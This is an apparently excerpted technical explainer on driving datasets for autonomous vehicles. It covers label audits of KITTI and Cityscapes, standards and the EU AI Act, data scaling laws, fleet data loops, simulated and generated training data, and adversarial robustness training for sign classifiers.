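Most research relies on very few of the available datasets. Yoo and colleagues searched more than 26,000 papers that cite at least one of five popular driving datasets. They used a language model to pick out the papers that introduced new real-world recordings, then checked the results by hand. They found 647 such papers from 2012 to 2026 (their appendix says 642), covering nearly 50 countries. A few datasets received the overwhelming majority of citations, and research concentrated on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, which were recorded in a handful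 of cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore.

Citations are an imperfect measure of use, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge, and older datasets have had longer to collect them. The concentration may also be partly sensible, because many of the neglected datasets are small, poorly labelled or no longer available to download. But Yoo and colleagues say nobody has systematically sorted the poor datasets from the valuable ones. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end model, on neglected recordings from northern Europe and India, and it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered. They give selected examples but no failure rate, so the test shows that these datasets can expose errors, not that errors are more common in them.

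A good score on the popular benchmarks mostly reflects performance in a few places. It may also reflect performance with a few sensor layouts, since even small changes in where a sensor is mounted can noticeably reduce accuracy.

Private fleets collect far more driving data than the NVIDIA recordings, which would amount to about 51,000 miles at an assumed average of 30 mph. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had taken in data from over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously. Companies repeatedly use software to flag their fleets' likely mistakes, have people relabel those cases, and put the retrained network back into the cars. Waymo, for example, uses a separate model to find poor driving decisions.

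However, a fleet can drive many miles and still miss situations, because it records only the roads its customers use. Waymo, for example, served only 11 American metropolitan areas in May 2026. The feedback loop also returns only cases that the software flags, so the training data omits any mistake that neither the car nor the checking model detects. Outsiders can't inspect the recordings, so anyone evaluating such a system has to ask the company for its coverage table and an explanation of how it filled in the cells.

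### Labelling costs and borderline cases

A dataset that covers every situation is still of little use if its labels are wrong, and careful labelling is slow. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports how long it took to relabel the pedestrians in part of KITTI. Having people draw boxes directly took 44 seconds per box and produced 2,833 boxes. Combining this with a second method, in which people first marked each person with a point, took 104 seconds per box and produced 3,078. Several people then checked what each box contained, which took another 38 seconds per box in the simplest version and 125 seconds in the most thorough. At the slowest rates, drawing and checking the 3,078 pedestrian boxes takes about 195 hours.

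Much of that effort goes into borderline cases. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists, so a labeller has to decide what to call someone leaning against a bicycle. Penquitt and colleagues replaced the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. At least 11 people answered each question, and the researchers multiplied the shares of matching answers. If 10 of 11 people say an object is human and 8 of 11 say it is standing or walking, the result is 0.91 × 0.73, or about 0.66. The object then counts as a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

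This kind of label, called a soft label, records the disagreement between labellers instead of reducing it to one class. It also helps a developer find unclear instructions. For example, if most of the disputed boxes contain people with bicycles, more labellers won't help, and the developer needs to add a sentence to the class definition.

Low-effort corrections can make a dataset worse. In the same study, asking the single question introduced several hundred new errors, and the low-quality methods added more errors than they removed. Automatic labelling carries a related risk when people only confirm what the software proposes. A later study of four datasets, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), compared answers given with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised agreement with that class by 6.1 percentage points on Cityscapes street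 scenes and by 16.8 points for kitchen objects in COCO, but did not raise it on KITTI. Reviewers should therefore label some objects without seeing the software's answer, so that the developer can measure the effect.

### Audits of missing and wrong labels

A missing bounding box affects both training and testing. If a cyclist has no box, for example, the detector is trained to treat the cyclist's pixels as background, and in testing, correctly detecting the cyclist counts as a false positive.

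In 2020 the computer vision company Roboflow checked by hand 15,000 images from a widely used dataset that the online school Udacity had published for its course on self-driving cars. It found problems in 4,986 of them (33%), including thousands of unlabelled vehicles, hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians and dozens of unlabelled cyclists. It also found that 217 images showing vehicles, pedestrians or street lights had no labels at all. According to VentureBeat, a contractor had labelled the images using both machine learning and human workers. Udacity told Sophos that the dataset was purely educational, that it had never claimed the labels were complete, and that its own car drove only on a closed track. The audit is therefore poor evidence about the data that car makers used.

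KITTI is a better test because researchers have relied on it for over a decade. In a 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues compared 896 original pedestrian boxes in 1,497 KITTI images with the new labels. The share of missing or badly placed boxes was between 18% and 49%, depending on what they counted. The 49% figure includes people who appear tiny in the image and people in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care". The 18% figure leaves out those regions, requires a height of at least 25 pixels and sets the soft-label threshold at 0.8. With a minimum height of 40 pixels, the published counts give about 13%.

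The 2026 study extended the comparison to seven classes in KITTI and eight in Cityscapes. Its strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80% of the labelling responses agreed. The percentages are relative to the number of original boxes:

| Label error | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
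| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 60% more objects that the study reports in KITTI are thus mostly small, unclear or deliberately ignored. Among KITTI's large, clear objects, badly placed boxes are a bigger problem than missing boxes.

The car's speed determines whether the small objects matter. An object of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears $fH/d$ pixels high, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 700 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall is 40 pixels high at about 30 m and 25 pixels high at about 48 m. A car at 30 mph can stop within 30 m on dry asphalt but, by the formula in the stop sign study, needs about 51 m on a wet road. A dataset that ignores everything below 40 pixels would leave out pedestrians that this car has to detect on a wet road. Developers should base the minimum size on the ODD's speeds rather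 than copy it from a benchmark.

Correcting KITTI's labels also changed which detector scored highest. RT-DETR, which Penquitt and colleagues had trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 in average precision against those labels but only 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text and was not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Detectors trained on the original labels had probably learned to ignore the same objects as the labellers. KITTI was an exception to the largely stable rankings that the researchers report across their datasets.

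Checking everything by hand is expensive, so developers often use a detector to propose likely label errors. One simple method takes every detection that matches no existing label and shows people the most confident ones first. In the 2026 study, it outperformed three methods that were more complex. At its best setting on KITTI, 57% of its proposals were real errors, and it found 62% of all errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Reviewing every unmatched detection found nearly all the errors, but fewer than one in 50 of those detections pointed to a real error.

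Such tools can't find an unlabeled object that the detector also misses. In the 2025 pedestrian audit, one detector flagged 186 of 330 label errors and another flagged 260. To estimate how many errors remain, a developer needs people to check a random sample from scratch. Experts did this for the new labels in the 2026 study and found that 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes were still unlabeled, compared with 41.5% and 11.1% in the original labels.

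Some labels are correct for one sensor but wrong for another. *AutoVDC* (2025), which used vision-language models to look for bad annotations, identified 39 in its KITTI test set. These included vans labelled as cars, badly fitting boxes, and boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. A hidden object may well exist in the three-dimensional scene, but a detector that uses only camera images can't learn anything sensible from its box.

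### What the standards and the AI Act ask of data

Two international documents cover this work for road vehicles, and neither specifies how many images are enough. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, test them, and show that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable. A coverage table helps with the known scenarios, but as the clean-lens example illustrates, it can't show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptable.

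ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI components themselves and gives the dataset its own life cycle, from requirements through collection and labelling to maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning each required property into a measurable limit that engineers can trace back to a safety goal. For the hidden child in low sun, the goal might be to avoid hitting pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars. The dataset requirement would then set a minimum number of separate encounters in that cell and a maximum share of missing bounding boxes, and an audit report would provide evidence that the dataset meets both limits.

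For high-risk AI systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets the completeness requirement mentioned earlier. It also requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the geographical setting in which the system will operate. Providers have to document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, identify gaps, and say how they will address them.

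These duties apply only indirectly to type-approved vehicles. The Act exempts AI in products covered by the vehicle type-approval regulations from most of its provisions, including Article 10. The European Commission must, however, take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components under those regulations. A car maker would therefore have to meet such data requirements only once they appear in type-approval law.

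The amendments of July 2026 don't seem to have changed this. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), alters the AI Act and the sector laws for aviation and machinery, but its title names no vehicle regulation. It moved machinery to a similar indirect arrangement, in which the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the Act covers directly, such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

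## Obtaining data on rare situations

Suppose a coverage table has an empty cell for wheelchair users crossing at dusk, and the developer wants 1,000 examples. If a car meets this situation once per 100,000 miles on average, collecting them takes about 100 million miles of driving. A hypothetical fleet of 50 test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 27 years. If half a million customers' cars each drove 30 miles a day, they would cover the distance in a week, but nobody could store and watch 15 million miles of video a day. The developer therefore has to pick the right clips out of a large fleet's driving or create the situation on purpose.

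| Method | What it supplies | Source of labels | Main costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More driving by test cars | Real images from the right sensors | People, often correcting software | Driving, storage, labelling | Mostly common scenes |
| Selection from a customer fleet | Real clips from many places | People, often correcting software | A large fleet, uploads, review | Software overlooks errors |
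| Roadside recording | Real crashes and breakdowns | People | Fixed sensors, long waits | Few places, different viewpoint |
| Staged scenes | Chosen objects in chosen positions | The script, then people | Actors, props, a closed road | Little variety, acted behaviour |
| Classical simulation | Any scene that someone has modelled | The simulator | Modelling, computing | Artificial look and behaviour |
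| Generated video | Realistic-looking scenes on request | The layout given to the generator | Computing, checking | Images that don't match the labels |

Searching other groups' recordings before making new ones makes sense, but takes more work than it should. Yoo and colleagues point out that nobody can search across datasets for situations such as night-time city driving, and that each dataset needs its own conversion software.

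### How driving models improve with more data

Driving more is the simplest way to get data on rare situations, but *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each extra fleet hour consists mainly of common scenes, so rare events become steadily more expensive to collect. For the dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), researchers recorded for two years and filtered for events such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. This left 1,000 nine-second clips, or two and a half hours.

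In scaling studies, researchers measure the effect of additional data by training the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets and fitting a curve to its errors. In an open-loop test, the error is usually the distance between the model's predicted path and the path the human driver took.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used up to 4 million clips, or about 30,000 hours, in a study with the Chinese car maker Li Auto. They fitted a power law,

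$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188},$$

where $X$ is the number of clips and $Y$ the normalised error. Doubling the data reduces the error by $1 - 2^{-0.188}$, or about 12%. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

At the chip maker NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple camera-based network on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Their best-fitting curve for the overall error has a floor,

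$$y = \epsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c},$$

where $x$ is the number of hours, $c$ is negative and $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They estimate that reducing the error of the 8,192-hour model by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% reduction 29,000 and a 5% reduction 273,000. The fitted values put the largest possible reduction at about 7%. The floor depends on the network as well as the data, because a larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

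Naumann and colleagues also compared common and less common manoeuvres. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Between 16 and 8,192 hours of data, the fitted error fell by about 42% for lane keeping, 41% for turns and 30% for lane changes. Lane changes, the least common manoeuvre, therefore improved least. Turns improved almost as much as lane keeping, but their curve had begun to level off.

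Lane changes are still far from rare, since 3% of 8,192 hours is about 250 hours. The whole dataset covers a little over 400,000 km (about 250,000 miles), so an event that happens once per 100,000 miles would occur two or three times. A curve for lane changes can't show how the network would learn from so few examples.

The largest of these studies comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, enough for about 56 of the invented dusk crossings. They increased model size, data and computing power together and found that the loss followed a power law plus a constant,

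$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used for training and $b$ is negative. With ten times the computing power, the best use was a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. The researchers fitted separate curves for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for rare situations. Their models also received the positions of road users and lanes from existing perception software, so the study doesn't show whether more data would help a network recognise a wheelchair.

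### Better predictions and safer driving

A model can predict recorded paths more accurately without driving better. In closed-loop simulation, Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, although errors in predicting recorded paths (open-loop errors) kept falling. The safety score in Zheng and colleagues' simulations also rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

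Waymo's closed-loop failures, by contrast, kept falling as training grew, possibly because its models didn't use images and so couldn't be affected by how a simulator looks. Naumann and colleagues tried to adapt their network to the simulated images, but this didn't remove the plateau. They attributed part of the plateau to imitation learning. A network that learns by copying good drivers has few examples of a car drifting out of its lane, so it doesn't learn how to recover.

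Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained an imitation model on up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data, excluding scenes with traffic lights. The model's driving improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. The researchers then applied a simple classifier to the network's internal values to extract its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. More data improved these predictions much more for vehicles driving straight than for those turning or reversing.

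In simulated near-collisions, the models often made a prediction for the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected wrong predictions inside the network, it planned a safer path. This suggests that the models could plan around a danger once they recognised it, but that more data from ordinary driving did little to help them recognise it in time.

### Adding examples of one rare situation

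Zheng and colleagues tested the alternative directly. They picked two kinds of situation that their model handled badly, both involving side roads, and added examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million clips:

| Situation | Clips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change at a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
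| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

With about four times as many clips, the error for lane changes at side roads fell by a third, from 0.788 to 0.529. The error for joining a main road started at 0.786 and fell by a quarter. According to the power law for the whole dataset, cutting the average error by a third would take about eight times as much data of every kind, or some 14 million more clips, whereas the targeted approach took about 17,000. The comparison is rough, because the power law describes an average over all situations, and Zheng and colleagues measured only open-loop error.

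A model may also need no examples of a situation if its training data includes the parts separately. Zheng and colleagues left out all clips of cars steering around obstacles at motorway speed, but kept clips of fast driving and of steering around obstacles at low speed. With 2 million training clips, the model handled the missing combination about as well as similar situations it had been trained on. This helps with empty cells that combine familiar conditions, but not with an object that appears in no recording.

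### The fleet data loop

A fleet data loop looks for targeted examples in the driving that customers already do. For the wheelchair users, the full sequence might look like this:

1. **Flag.** A car saves a clip because the driver braked suddenly, the camera and lidar disagreed, or an object appeared at close range without warning. A reviewer sees that the detector missed a wheelchair user.
2. **Retrieve.** Engineers use that clip, or a description of it, to search stored recordings and to tell the fleet's cars what to save.
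3. **Label.** People discard false matches and draw the correct boxes.
4. **Retrain.** Developers add most of the new clips to the existing training data and keep some back, recorded in other places.
5. **Test.** They run the new network on the clips they kept back and on all earlier tests.
6. **Redeploy.** The cars receive the new network, and the search for errors starts again.

The earlier tests matter because a network can lose old abilities when it learns new ones, a problem called forgetting. To measure it, the researchers behind *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) built a test set of 1,000 rare scenes. They had a language model extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions and gave each element a rarity score. In its usual form, this score is

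$$\mathrm{idf}(t) = \log\frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $N$ is the number of scenes and $n_t$ the number that contain element $t$. An element found in half of 100,000 scenes scores 0.7, and one found in ten scenes scores 9.2. People then checked the top-ranked scenes, which is necessary because a mistake in a description can look like a rare element. A wheelchair that the description leaves out gets no score at all.

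Selection reduces the video people have to watch, but not the miles the fleet has to drive. Suppose the software saves only one in five of the dusk crossings. The fleet then has to drive 500 million miles to collect 1,000 of them, which takes its half a million cars about a month. If one in 50 saved clips shows a dusk crossing, people have to review 50,000 clips.

### Errors that nobody flags

If a detector misses a wheelchair user on the pavement, and the driver doesn't brake and no other sensor detects the person, the car saves no data. The data collection loop then can't correct the error, and the person may move into the road on another day.

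This can make the loop look more successful than it is. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 detection errors a month. In 700 of them the object flickers in and out of view, and the software flags half. In the other 300 the detector misses the object throughout, and the software flags 1%. The developer sees 353 errors. If retraining removes all the flickering, the developer sees only three errors the next month, a fall of 99%, but the true number has fallen by 70%.

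To find the rest, the developer needs sources that don't depend on the car's own perception. People can label a random sample of drives from scratch. After a drive, software can also use later frames, in which a distant pedestrian has become large and clear, to determine when the detector should have responded. Accident reports and complaints from other road users add cases that neither method finds.

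### Roadside recordings and staged scenes

Crashes are too rare and dangerous to wait for in a test car. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer, Greer and colleagues, 2025) presents the TUM (Technical University of Munich) Traffic Accident dataset. It contains ten real crash sequences from a motorway near Munich, recorded by four roadside cameras and by lidars. The 48,144 labelled frames contain 294,924 two-dimensional and 93,012 three-dimensional bounding boxes. They show events that nobody could safely stage at speed, such as a vehicle overturning and another on fire.

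The researchers also ran automatic analysis on 128 days of recordings. It counted 831,969 vehicles and reported 120 breakdowns, about one per 7,000 vehicles. Their accident detector applies rules to the vehicles' paths, then uses a neural network to confirm the result. Because the rules recognise only rear-end collisions, other crashes may never reach the network. Roadside selection, like a fleet loop, can therefore miss events that its detectors don't recognise.

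Ten crashes on one stretch of motorway are too few to represent crashes in general. The images also show traffic from a different position than a car's camera would, so they are probably more useful for learning how vehicles move in a crash than for training the car's detector.

Staging works well for situations that are rare but harmless to recreate, such as the stopped school buses that a school district in Austin, Texas, provided for recordings. The developer can choose the light, distance and angle, and knows in advance what each clip contains. However, staged recordings may have too little variety. If one actor in one wheelchair makes a hundred passes, the network gets thousands of training frames of the same person and chair.

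### Simulated scenes added to real data

In a classical simulator such as CARLA, people build three-dimensional models of roads and objects, and software renders the camera images. The simulator stores the position of every object, so its labels are exact and need no manual annotation. Zimmer and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, DeepAccident, with 691 simulated crashes based on American accident reports. That is far more than their ten real crashes, but they consider the simulated scenes unrealistic.

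Newer simulators start from real recordings. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds examples of the car in unusual positions, which are scarce in recordings because human drivers rarely drift out of their lane. It rebuilds recorded streets using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small coloured blobs that software can render from new angles. It then moves the car up to 2 m sideways and 20 m along the road, and simulates how the surrounding traffic reacts. A rule-based planner with access to every vehicle's true position supplies the path for the network to copy.

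They trained each planner on about 100,000 real scenes, with and without simulated ones, and tested it on real scenes. The score runs to 100, and human drivers reach 90.3 on the broad test:

| Planner | Broad test, real data only | With simulation | Hard scenes, real data only | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 81.5 | 84.4 | 61.3 | 66.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.2 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
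| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 82.3 | 84.6 | 67.1 | 72.4 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 84.0 | 84.6 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

Every planner improved by 0.6 to 2.9 points on the broad test of 12,146 scenes. The widely quoted gain of 8.6 points comes from a benchmark that combines the 244 hard scenes with 4,164 rendered ones. These rendered scenes were made with the same technique as the added training data, so some of that gain may come from training on similarly rendered images.

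Some aspects of driving got worse. On the hard real scenes, DiffusionDrive's score for one measure of comfort fell from 79.6 to 59.6. The collision score fell by 1.2 points for LTF and 1.7 for the smaller GTRS-Dense, or about three or four scenes.

More simulation didn't always help either. LTF began to get worse once it was trained on as many simulated scenes as real ones, while DiffusionDrive kept improving. Tian and colleagues attribute this to LTF planning only one path per scene. If the car passes an obstacle on the left in some examples and on the right in others, a network that averages them may steer into it. DiffusionDrive can represent both paths.

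### The gap between simulated and real images

Simulated data can differ from real data in how things look and behave. Tian and colleagues list jitter between frames and unrealistic light and shadows among the possible faults in their images. They removed poorly reconstructed streets, but still found that performance could fall as faults accumulated in the training data.

The way traffic behaves in the scenes also matters. The smaller version of GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 on the benchmark when trained on 120,000 scenes in which traffic reacted to the car, and 43.7 when trained on 141,000 scenes in which traffic ignored it. The larger version showed a similar difference. The gaps are small, but in both cases the smaller, more realistic dataset led to the higher score.

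Networks trained on rendered images can perform worse on real ones than networks trained on photographs, even when the renderings are good. In traffic sign tests by Sielemann and colleagues, the network trained on rendered signs made more than ten times as many errors on real German signs as the one trained on real photographs.

Adding simulated images only for the rare class can teach the network to recognise the rendering instead of the object. If every wheelchair user in the training data is rendered and almost everyone else is real, the network may detect wheelchair users in simulated tests but miss them on the road. Rendering ordinary pedestrians in the same streets makes this shortcut less useful.

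### Video from learned world models

A world model is a network that learns from recordings how scenes look and change, and can then generate new video without anyone building each object by hand. For *FPD-Drive* (2026), researchers specified the objects and their positions, a road map, the camera's position and a text description, and a generator produced matching video. They added 158,800 generated scenes to about 240,000 existing ones for the Pro version of their planner. Almost 99% of the new scenes were turns, which their existing data underrepresented. Turns are still common on the road, so they are a much easier case than a crash or an unfamiliar vehicle.

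Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm call world models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos and OpenAI's Sora 2 pivotal tools that let a driving system simulate possible futures and detect hazards before they occur. They also argue that synthetic data can supply many dangerous situations at lower cost. A world model can also help without generating training clips. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains the driving network to predict future images, so that it learns more from each real recording than it would from the driver's path alone.

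The case for generated data is strongest for new combinations of familiar things. A generator trained on many examples of wheelchair users by day and of streets at dusk may produce convincing scenes of wheelchair users at dusk, much as Zheng and colleagues' planner handled a combination of speed and obstacle that was not in its training data.

Generated video helps less with things that the recordings lack. Suppose a generator is trained on video of only ten wheelchair users. It can place them in 10,000 new scenes, but the clips may show only ten chairs and a few ways of moving, so they aren't 10,000 independent examples. If the recordings contain no powered wheelchairs, the generator may draw them wrongly or not at all. Training it on a wider range of video can reduce this problem, but a developer who doesn't think of powered wheelchairs still won't ask the generator for them.

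The labels are also less certain than in a classical simulator, because they come from the requested layout and the generator may put a person in the wrong place or leave them out. FPD-Drive uses a vision-language model as an evaluator, but such models also have gaps, as the weather-tagging test showed. So people need to check a sample of the generated clips, and the developer needs real recordings of the rare situation that neither the generator nor the driving network was trained on. Even recordings of a few dozen real wheelchair users at dusk can reveal that a network has learned to recognise only generated ones.

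## Training for robustness when data are limited

Too few training examples can be enough to make a network brittle. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to withstand deliberately chosen perturbations. Under attack, it still classified almost all its training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. The network was evidently large enough to become robust on the 50,000 training images, but these were too few for the robustness to carry over to new images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, accuracy on unperturbed images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

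A developer who can't record more data can still change how the network trains on existing data. Each method has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on clean inputs or more computation.

### One example for accuracy, several for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues explain the gap with a model simple enough to solve. It has two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The first has a typical pattern $v$, a list of $d$ numbers of size about 1, and the second has the opposite pattern, $-v$. Each example is its class's pattern plus Gaussian noise,

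$$x = y\,v + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ contains $d$ independent standard normal values. The learner doesn't know $v$. It multiplies each of its $n$ examples by the label and averages the results to get weights $w$. A new image then gets the label $+1$ if $\sum_i w_i x_i$ is positive.

Averaging over $n$ examples leaves noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in every weight. This noise barely affects ordinary accuracy, because the errors in thousands of weights largely cancel. But as with the linear classifier described earlier, an attacker who can change each input by up to $e$ can lower the margin by $e\sum_i |w_i|$. Noise increases this sum without increasing the margin. More examples reduce the noise and so weaken the attack.

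Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has 3,072 inputs, every pattern value is +1 or −1, $\sigma$ is 5 and $e$ is 0.25. A classifier built from one example labels about 98% of new images correctly, but only about half under attack. A classifier built from five examples labels about 99% correctly under attack.

For the general result, $\sigma$ is a small fixed multiple of $d^{1/4}$. One example is then enough for an ordinary error rate of at most 1%, with high probability. The number needed for a low error rate under attack satisfies

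$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{e^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that Schmidt and colleagues leave unspecified. For 3,072 inputs, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, but this isn't the number of examples required. The constants and $e^2$ also matter, and the lower limit is smaller by a further factor of $\log d$, which is about 8 here. The formula instead describes growth. For a camera frame with 4.2 million inputs, with enough noise that one example again gives 98% ordinary accuracy, the calculation in the illustration gives roughly ten times as many examples.

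The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. With few examples, even the best estimate of the pattern is so faint that an attacker can subtract it from the image without exceeding $e$. The altered image then contains nothing the algorithm has learned to recognise from the examples.

### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

The result assumes that every input has equal, independent noise and that the learner starts with no knowledge of the particular pattern. Real images don't fit this description of noise, and a network already trained on other images starts with some knowledge.

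Schmidt and colleagues also solved a model in which every input value is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each value back to +1 or −1, so one training example is again enough, even under attack. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or white, and adding a similar thresholding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 colour photographs. Shade, dirt and distance turn the few flat colours of a traffic sign into a wide range of values in the camera image, so thresholding would probably help much less with signs than it did on MNIST.

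Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness. They found that robustness depends on the accuracy of the labels and the distance between classes, as well as on the number of examples and the number of inputs per example. A developer should therefore correct a dataset's labels before starting robust training. Most of the theory they reviewed assumes simple data distributions, and most of the papers study one property at a time.

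### Training on corrupted images

The simplest method is to corrupt the training images and keep their labels. If $T$ is a randomly chosen corruption, which may also leave the image unchanged, the developer looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[J(\theta, T(x_i), y_i)\big],$$

where $J$ is the loss for one image. In practice, software picks a new corruption type and severity each time an image comes up in training. For a system with cameras and lidar, it should apply the same fog density to both.

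Detailed weather effects can take much more computation than noise and blur, which take almost none. Simulating fog took 288 milliseconds per image in tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues. At that rate, a million images would take 80 hours on one such machine, so developers may prefer to prepare them in advance.

Corruption added to training images must leave the correct answer visible. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) added random cropping to the training of two classifiers of German traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images fell by 22 percentage points for YOLOv5-cls, a convolutional network, and by 4 for ViT-small, a small vision transformer. Accuracy on signs with adversarial shadows fell by 25 and 15 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that cropping removed the parts that distinguish one sign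 from another.

Training a network on some corruptions often doesn't protect it against others. The noise-trained network described earlier, for example, failed on JPEG compression. This is another reason to keep the test corruptions out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer replaces the random corruption with the most damaging perturbation the software can find:

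$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le e} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The expression $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le e$ means that no input value changes by more than $e$. The software can't solve the inner problem exactly, so it searches with projected gradient descent, the repeated attack described earlier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common version with a limit of eight steps out of 255:

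1. Start with a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each input value, and move every value two steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any value that has gone beyond the limit back to it.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the search has made ten moves.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

This makes a training iteration about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. The finished network runs as fast as before.

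Faster versions of adversarial training perturb each image in a single step, with varying success. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one such method, N-FGSM, came within about one percentage point of the ten-step method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the three smaller perturbation sizes. At the largest size, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to zero, while the ten-step method still reached 4.1%. Models trained with a single-step attack therefore need to be tested with a stronger one.

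Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The losses below cover only models for which Bunzel found a figure for exactly the same network design:

| Images | Limit on the perturbation | Models with an exact match | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy, all models |
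|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 41 | 7.9 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 10 | 14.0 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

The true cost may be higher, because some robust models trained on extra or generated images that their ordinary counterparts didn't have.

The loss can be much larger on traffic signs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues adversarially trained their two sign classifiers, then tested them on an attack left out of training. The attack searches for a shadow whose shape and darkness make a classifier misread the sign.

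| Classifier | Clean signs, before | Clean signs, after | Shadowed signs, before | Shadowed signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95% | 74% | 56% | 69% |
| ViT-small | 96% | 68% | 23% | 60% |

The protection extended to the new attack, raising the two classifiers' accuracy by 13 and 37 points. But it would increase the total number of signs classified correctly only if more than about 61% of signs had such a shadow for the first classifier, and more than about 43% for the second. A car that misreads a quarter of ordinary signs would be unusable. The losses of accuracy on ordinary signs are far above the averages in Bunzel's comparison, so better training might reduce them.

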